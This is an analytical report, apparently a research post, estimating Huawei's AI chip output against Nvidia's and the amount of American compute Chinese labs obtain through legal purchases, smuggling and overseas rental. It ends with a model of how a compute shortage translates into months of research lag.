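Rising prices confirm that Ascends are scarce. In September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000) for a 950DT, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, and far above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed when it found that the chip matched Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. The 950PR's price also rose during the year, from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, so the shortage isn't limited to chips with HBM. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia, which would be half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs for 2026.

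### With Chinese HBM alone, and with heavy smuggling

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make if its only HBM came from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory company. In 2026 it could make the 240,000 950DTs in the table, which would have about 0.5% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. By 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 1% of Nvidia's total of close to 100 million.

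This case is harsher than losing all foreign parts, because it also excludes the 950PR. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those with Chinese memory, it would have about 495,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, a little over 2% of Nvidia's total. Huawei would therefore lose somewhat less than half of its computing power without foreign memory.

At the other extreme, Epoch AI supposes that in 2028 Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would be several hundred times what Epoch AI thinks Huawei got from smugglers for its 2026 chips, and would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative.

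That price now looks much too low. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for one unit of HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 36-gigabyte stack, that is about $110 a gigabyte. At that price, the memory in Epoch AI's scenario would cost around $300 billion.

The number of next-generation chips Huawei can sell may still depend on smuggled memory. According to Stan's summary of a report by The Information, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers. If it is right, the first Ascend to match the H200 on paper will depend on memory that neither Samsung nor SK Hynix may legally sell to China. At the broker's price, the 288 gigabytes in each chip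 would cost about $32,000.

### Measuring output by memory bandwidth

Huawei's output compares somewhat better with Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for generating text. Epoch AI estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce chips with the total bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s in 2026, or 1.4% of Nvidia's, compared with 0.5% for arithmetic. This would rise to 2.8 million, or 3.2%, by 2028. Adding the 950PRs and the chips with foreign memory brings the 2026 figure to roughly 1.2 million H100s, between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's.

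Epoch AI explains the gap in arithmetic as the product of two ratios:

gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's usable HBM) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's compute per gigabyte).

With Chinese HBM alone, this gives 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 in 2026 and 11 × 9 ≈ 100 in 2028. Huawei's memory supply catches up quickly over those two years, but Nvidia's chips do more and more arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028, slow chips would therefore hold Huawei back nearly as much as scarce memory. Huawei could put less memory with each logic die, as Nvidia may also do, but it would need more wafers from SMIC.

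### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% of Nvidia's |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
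| IFP | Not given | Not given | US total 21 to 49 times China's |

McGuire and Epoch AI reach similar shares from different numbers. McGuire's estimates for Huawei in 2026, when converted at the same rates, are about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in his high case and about 650,000 in his median case. Epoch AI's estimate is between them, at 880,000. McGuire also expected Nvidia to sell more chips than Epoch AI did, 6.75 million. He started from public estimates for 2025, doubled them for the high case, and assumed rapid growth, without modeling memory separately.

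McGuire called his high case very aggressive, but it was almost exactly right for 2025. He also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But in September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave nearly that range for 2026 and more than 800,000 for 2025. The error has limited importance because even the high case leaves Huawei far behind. McGuire calculates that it would allow fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems over three years, plus about 600 of the 8,192-chip SuperPoDs.

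Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, production rose instead, mainly because of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving large models or for reinforcement learning on them, but Huawei partly avoided this problem by designing the 950PR for prefill. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is still close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000.

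IFP compares countries instead of companies, and estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The ratio depends on the number format, because Blackwells count for more in FP4 than in FP8. A separate IFP analysis, of a cut-down Blackwell chip proposed for China, put the ratio at 31. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. This falls within IFP's range partly by coincidence, because IFP counts only the chips that American users get and assumes no smuggled parts.

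### Reasons to expect more

CXMT is growing faster than analysts expected. In 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that it would process 490,000 memory wafers a month in 2030, but the newer SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses imply about 500,000 in 2028. In the same figures, CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Little of the growth in 2026 adds to that year's chip output, because a memory wafer started in August isn't part of a finished Ascend until January. Epoch AI adjusts for this delay, which cuts its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Output of these chips should therefore jump in 2027 if CXMT keeps to its schedule.

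The quality of CXMT's memory is improving too. By August 2026 the company was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027. The worldwide memory shortage has made CXMT much more profitable. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, thinks this gives it more money to expand into HBM, although high prices for ordinary memory also give it a reason to keep making that.

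SMIC hopes to process half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030, and Huawei is adding two plants of its own. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes how doubled wafer capacity, smaller dies and advanced packaging could together give Chinese chip companies large volumes at reasonable yields. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC had record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive mentioned were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, so the revenue is weak evidence of Ascend production.

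Huawei's quickest way around the bottleneck would be to make more chips without HBM. Its roadmap through 2029 includes no more of them, according to Epoch AI, though the company could change its plans if memory stays scarce. These chips would be a better option if new model designs needed less bandwidth, but Nvidia could use those designs too.

Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it is 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now and more than half of Nvidia's output for 2026. Huawei would still not have caught up with Nvidia, but the extra chips would probably matter to Chinese labs that had been short of them for years.

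### Other Chinese chipmakers, and the limits of the comparison

Huawei made only about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. IDC counted a total of 1.65 million, including about 265,000 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, and 116,000 each from Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, a specialist chip designer. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, but ByteDance also buys from Cambricon and is getting 100,000 chips in 2026 from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company.

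These companies account for a smaller share of China's computing power than of its chips. Cambricon's and Hygon's best chips in 2025 were weaker than the 910C, according to the Reuters article *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's AI compute. On that assumption, all Chinese chipmakers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. DIGITIMES expects them to ship 2.1 million high-end chips, with Huawei taking somewhat more than half of the domestic market. If Huawei produced only half of the computing power, the total would be nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, less than 8% of Nvidia's. The smaller companies also compete with Huawei for wafers and HBM, so part of any increase in their output could reduce Huawei's.

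Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's does not measure China's share of the world's compute. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese labs use some of its chips. The comparison also leaves out the large numbers of chips that American companies have from Google, Amazon and AMD. For a Chinese lab that can get only domestic chips, Huawei's total output matters more than its ratio to Nvidia's. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are a little more than four times xAI's mid-2025 fleet, and all of Huawei's customers have to share them.

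## How much American computing power Chinese labs already use

American chips provide about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to the most detailed public count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made in China or rented abroad, mostly by the end of 2025.

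| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

These figures cover all Chinese users. Recommendation systems, chatbots and cloud customers take up much of the compute, so the labs that train frontier models have only part of it.

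### Chips bought legally

Legal sales are the easiest part to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s, Nvidia's 2020 flagship, before the controls of October 2022. Over the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, and then about 1.5 million H20s before the restriction of April 2025. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but together they make up almost half of the legal total in H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, which is especially important for inference, the H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, so the table greatly understates how much legal purchases have helped inference.

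Nvidia's reported 55% share of the Chinese market in 2025 is based on the number of cards rather than their computing power. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards out of 4 million, according to Khaleej Times. If all of them had been H20s, their combined computing power would have equaled 330,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000 Ascend 910Cs for the same year, which would equal almost 500,000 H100s. This fits Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of rated computing power in China. IDC's count for 2025 alone exceeds ChinaTalk's count of H20s over their entire time on sale, so IDC probably included weaker cards.

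Few American chips entered China legally in 2026. One forecast from early in the year was that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 B300s (range 150,000 to 600,000), or about 740,000 H100s in FP8. Legally imported H200s were to provide about 60% of this and Huawei's Ascend chips only a quarter. But most of the H200s never came, and Huawei's 2026 output is probably larger than the forecast total from all sources. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would have more than doubled China's stock of legally bought foreign computing power.

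### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between the low and high figures is larger than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

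For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed a dozen cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been sent on to China. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages imply that most of them did.
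- Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000, mostly B200s, would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then assumes that journalists and prosecutors have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median is only 530,000, partly because it discounts unproven allegations and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

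The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year. Sales per seller are much less certain, with a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips. The estimate also allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

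The two estimates count some of the same chips, so their fairly close medians are weaker confirmation than they seem. The second estimate also takes its main assumptions from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk also built on CNAS's work. Its figure of 452,000 is lower partly because it assumed that fewer chips were smuggled and that fewer of those were Blackwells.

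Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large for a single route. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found more diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its own total is almost certainly too low. Smuggling therefore probably amounts to several hundred thousand H100s, even if the median of 660,000 is wrong.

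Much of this hardware may be of little use for frontier training. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. That is enough to run or fine-tune finished models, but a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place. But other sellers are much bigger. Gate of the Era, for example, reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in about three months of 2025.

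### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. Zakaria started with the overseas clusters that Chinese companies were known to use, estimated a range of sizes for each, and added ranges for other data centers in America, Europe and Asia. He then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered arrangements. Cloud companies don't publish how much of their capacity Chinese customers use, and the four largest American ones declined to tell ChinaTalk.

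In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out leaves 16 million, subtracting those that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and accounting for smaller owners leaves 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that figure only by renting every remaining chip on the market. The lower bound is the sum of reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

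Kok and colleagues cite two later figures. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the November rule restricted such rentals, IFP projected that this overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The extra 1.8 million would have been about twice what Huawei makes in 2026, so Chinese companies were relying on rented chips for much of their growth in computing power.

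### How the estimates fit together

If 1 million rented H100-equivalents are 30% of the total, Chinese firms use about 3.3 million, including 2.3 million inside China. By ChinaTalk's figures, there were 1.8 million inside China around the end of 2025. Chinese chipmakers probably added another 1.1 million in 2026, bringing the number inside China to 2.9 million before counting newly smuggled chips. Rented chips would then be 26% of the total, which is close enough to 30% given how rough all these numbers are.

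The estimates agree less well on timing. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting 1 million H100-equivalents months before IFP expected them to reach that level. ChinaTalk may have allowed for too many undiscovered rentals. King's estimate of 670,000 in May 2026 is more consistent with IFP's forecast of 1 million in December.

The same calculation suggests that the American share of China's compute fell during 2026. The stock of Chinese-made chips would have grown from 0.9 million H100-equivalents to about 2 million, while American chips that were legally bought, smuggled or rented came to about 1.9 million, plus whatever smugglers brought in during the year. American chips would supply about half of the total, down from two-thirds. Their share of the compute actually delivered would be higher if Ascends run further below their peak speed than American chips do.

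Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ because they count different chips. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% at the end of 2025 covers only legally bought foreign chips and Huawei's own, or about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips raises the share to about 8%. Also adding a million rented chips raises it to between 13% and 14%, almost the same as ChinaTalk's estimate. A separate Epoch AI analysis of customs and production data found in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI compute made since 2022 had ended up in China.

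ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backward from the computing that China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models. He also arrived at 2.8 million, without having seen Zakaria's figure, but admitted that he had to guess a good deal and that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, but didn't give the number format. The figure would equal about 1.6 million H100s if it is in 16 bits, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China, but only 800,000 if it is in 8 bits.

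### Moonshot's chips

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Reports connect the company with four separate supplies of American chips.

The biggest known supply is a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba provides to Moonshot, in which it is one of the largest investors. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, described the cluster as a key part of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. According to The Next Web, Alibaba disputed the chip type but not the deal. The cluster has about a tenth as many chips as xAI had in mid-2025. If the chips are H200s and run at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could repeat Meituan's LongCat-2.0 training run in about 20 days. Meituan took more than a month with 50,000 Chinese chips.

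The White House made the most serious allegation on July 22. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand," probably to train its models. A GB300 combines B300s with a general-purpose Nvidia processor. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken US export rules. Buying the servers without a license would have broken them, but renting chips in Thailand probably would not have at the time. Kratsios didn't say how many chips were involved, so his claim is of little help in estimating how much compute Moonshot gained.

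Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. The same report said a larger K4 would require more of Nvidia's advanced chips. This supports part of Kratsios's account, though the sources were anonymous and may have had the same information as the White House. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that BIS confirmed it was formally investigating Chinese firms' access to advanced chips.

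*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Chinese financing documents that Bloomberg reported on in November. According to the documents, Moonshot signed a deal in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor and had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show how the drinks company got them.

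Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Nvidia and Supermicro said they did not deal with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export license.

Even if the documents are accurate, they describe a small amount of computing power. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 32 of them would contain 256 B300s, or about 590 H100-equivalents in FP8. That is about 3% of the Alibaba cluster. The deal would be better evidence of how restricted chips circulate in China than of where Moonshot gets most of its computing power.

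In early November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was also trying to rent chips in Europe. The company mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

### ByteDance and other large renters

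ByteDance probably rents more American computing power than any other Chinese company. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is the size of a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. By one rough estimate, ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle would reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s by the summer of 2026, or about 575,000 H100-equivalents in FP8. That would be more than half of ChinaTalk's total for all rented chips and nearly 30 times the size of Moonshot's cluster from Alibaba. An error about this site could change the national total by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

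ByteDance also uses Nvidia chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. Bankers were arranging a $480 million loan to buy more of them for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at about $40,000, so the loan would pay for at most 12,000 chips.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TechSpot. The practice increased steadily after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Techzine, citing the same report. Tencent instead signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). ChinaTalk counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s, which would make these chips equivalent to about 37,500 H100s.

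Smaller companies rent too. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia. Those chips could finish the earlier example of a training run, which takes nine days on 10,000 H100s, in about 16 days, and a run the size of LongCat-2.0's in a little over two months. Tan, however, thinks they are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest American models.

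The large companies and the startups have access to very different amounts of computing power. ByteDance may have access to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents abroad, in addition to its chips in China. Moonshot's known supply is in the tens of thousands, and its largest cluster belongs to a company that develops competing models. DeepSeek apparently started V4 on Blackwells, but nobody outside the company knows how many it has. National totals are a poor guide to how much any one lab would gain from more chips.

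### What a lab can do with rented chips

A lab can train a frontier model on rented chips about as well as on its own, because the chips constantly exchange data only with others in the same cluster. The lab just has to send in the training data and the program, and take out the finished weights. Ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with the data on hard drives and planned to bring the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

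Latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances, probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk claimed that it probably does, but a reader disagreed and argued that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad matter more, which is probably also true. Latency would be a serious problem if a lab split one training run between clusters in China and Malaysia, because every step would have to wait for the slower connection. It hardly matters if the whole run takes place in Johor, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly been training there or nearby for more than a year.

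Latency isn't a major obstacle to inference either. Light in a fiber takes about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back. A real connection is slower, but a chatbot user would barely notice the delay before the answer starts. The delay would matter more for agents that make many separate calls to a model.

Data rules affect some kinds of AI work much more than others. Companies can do pre-training abroad because it uses mainly public text, and they can do reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming there because it needs no personal information. Sending Chinese users' conversations abroad is harder, whether to train on them or to answer them. The practical solution, which industry experts described to Asia Times, is to train overseas and run the finished model in China. Running finished models also suits the H20s and Ascends that companies have in China.

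Renting has other drawbacks. A lab keeps no chips when its contract ends, although Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The lab's model weights and code are also stored on another company's machines. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreign customers from American cloud providers, and Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the United States. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, also require chips on site. None of these drawbacks slows training while the contract lasts.

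### What the preference for Nvidia shows

Chinese labs go to a lot of trouble to get Nvidia's chips. They train in foreign countries and buy hardware without the maker's support, even though Beijing urges them to use domestic chips. Bloomberg estimated that the price in the disputed Moonshot documents was about 350% above the American rate. This is good evidence that labs think an extra Nvidia chip is worth much more than it costs in the United States.

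The high prices labs pay for Nvidia's chips are weaker evidence that those chips are much better than Huawei's. Labs in a shortage will pay high prices for anything that works, and the prices of Huawei's Ascend chips have risen too. A Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. A lab that wants to train a model this winter may choose Nvidia because a smuggler or a cloud company can deliver sooner.

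Relative prices inside China are more informative. The disputed contract works out at about $250,000 per B300, or $110,000 per H100-equivalent in FP8. Huawei's 950DT, at $35,000, costs $70,000 per H100-equivalent. If the documents are right, someone agreed to pay over 50% more to rent Nvidia chips than it would cost to buy Huawei chips with the same total peak speed. That would suggest that buyers place substantial value on Nvidia's software, links and memory, beyond its advantage in peak speed. But the rental price may include electricity, hosting and a premium for legal risk, and one contract cannot establish a market price.

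Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia's H20 don't necessarily reflect problems with Huawei's software. They spent nearly $18 billion on about 1.5 million H20s, or $12,000 each, although Huawei's 910C does several times as much arithmetic. But the H20 cost about $3,000 per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with about $8,000 for a 910C priced at $26,000. A company that needed chips for inference would therefore have had good reason to buy H20s even if Huawei's software had been perfect.

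## How extra computing power becomes research progress

Labs spend most of their research compute on work that never reaches the public. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. The rest of the research budget paid for experiments, synthetic data, trial runs and unreleased models. A shortage of chips can therefore slow a lab long before its final training run starts.

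The estimate relies on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so its figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Press reports put research compute at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the research and development total would be $6 billion, and the final runs would account for about 8% of it instead of 10%.

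Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found much the same pattern at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
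| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The percentages are shares of spending. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a long training run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

A lab that is behind should be able to skip some experiments by learning from published papers, rumors and rivals' models which ideas work. It could then put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits this theory, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

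### What a lab can do with more chips

With more computing power, developers can train a model with more weights, on more text, or both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50 times as many as Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Smaller runs seem to limit a model's knowledge in particular. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper on that model, says the model has narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it had "fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations).

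Experiments determine what goes into the final training run. Researchers try new designs and data mixtures on small models, then test the promising ones at larger sizes. If a lab uses nine times as much compute on experiments as on its final run, and each experiment takes 1% as much compute as that run, it can try 900 ideas. With half as much compute for experiments, it can try 450, or test all 900 on smaller models, where some of the results may not hold at full size.

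Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a new pre-training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Its researchers saw steady improvement as they increased that compute, and they expected further increases to help.

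Labs can also use compute to make training data. For V3.2, DeepSeek had AI agents write questions that take web searches to answer. Other agents tried to answer them, and another checked the results. DeepSeek kept only the hard questions, where the official answer was correct and every attempt was wrong. Agents also built 1,827 simulated environments with tasks such as planning a three-day trip within a complicated budget, where a good plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check. This work is all inference, so a lab with fewer chips can make fewer such tasks.

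AI agents can also do some of the research, and more chips let a lab run more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better AI gets more research work out of each chip and reduces the number of tasks that need a human. The remaining human tasks still limit the whole project's progress, because plenty of one kind of work can't make up for a lack of another. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If a thousand agents propose experiments and the lab has enough chips to run only fifty of those experiments, most of the agents add little.

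Serving customers helps pay for future chips but leaves fewer chips for research in the meantime. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing power. From November 15, users of DeepSeek's website and app faced limits on their conversations. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported that Chinese labs short of compute were releasing new models more slowly and turning to agent software and application suites to keep growing.

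### A simple model of the lag

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so halving the operations needed for a given result doubles it. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, which grows by a factor *G* each year at the frontier. A lab with *r* times less compute but equally good methods is then where the frontier was *L* years ago, with *G*^*L* = *r*. This gives

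*L* = ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*G*).

With *G* = 12, a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute is ln(10) ÷ ln(12) = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months. Doubling a lab's compute shortens its lag by ln(2) ÷ ln(12) years, or a little over three months, however far behind it is.

One way to get a *G* of 12 is for physical compute to grow fourfold each year and efficiency threefold. Fourfold is the low end of Epoch AI's four-to-sixfold range for annual growth in frontier training compute. OpenAI's total compute seems to be growing about as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Chips offer about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so OpenAI would get about 4.5 times as much compute as in 2025.

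Efficiency is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Its author says the guess might change from day to day.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | *G* | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Gain from doubling compute |
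|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2× | 5 | 17 months | 5.2 months |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 11 months | 3.3 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 10 months | 3.1 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 7 months | 2.1 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag because the frontier passed the follower's current level more recently. The follower still has a tenth of the frontier's effective compute in every row.

The 2.5× in the top row is the growth rate of the total computing power of all AI chips sold. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, by using a larger share of the chips or running longer, but not forever. Growth in frontier training runs may therefore slow over a decade, and the same shortage of compute would then set a lab back by more months than it does today.

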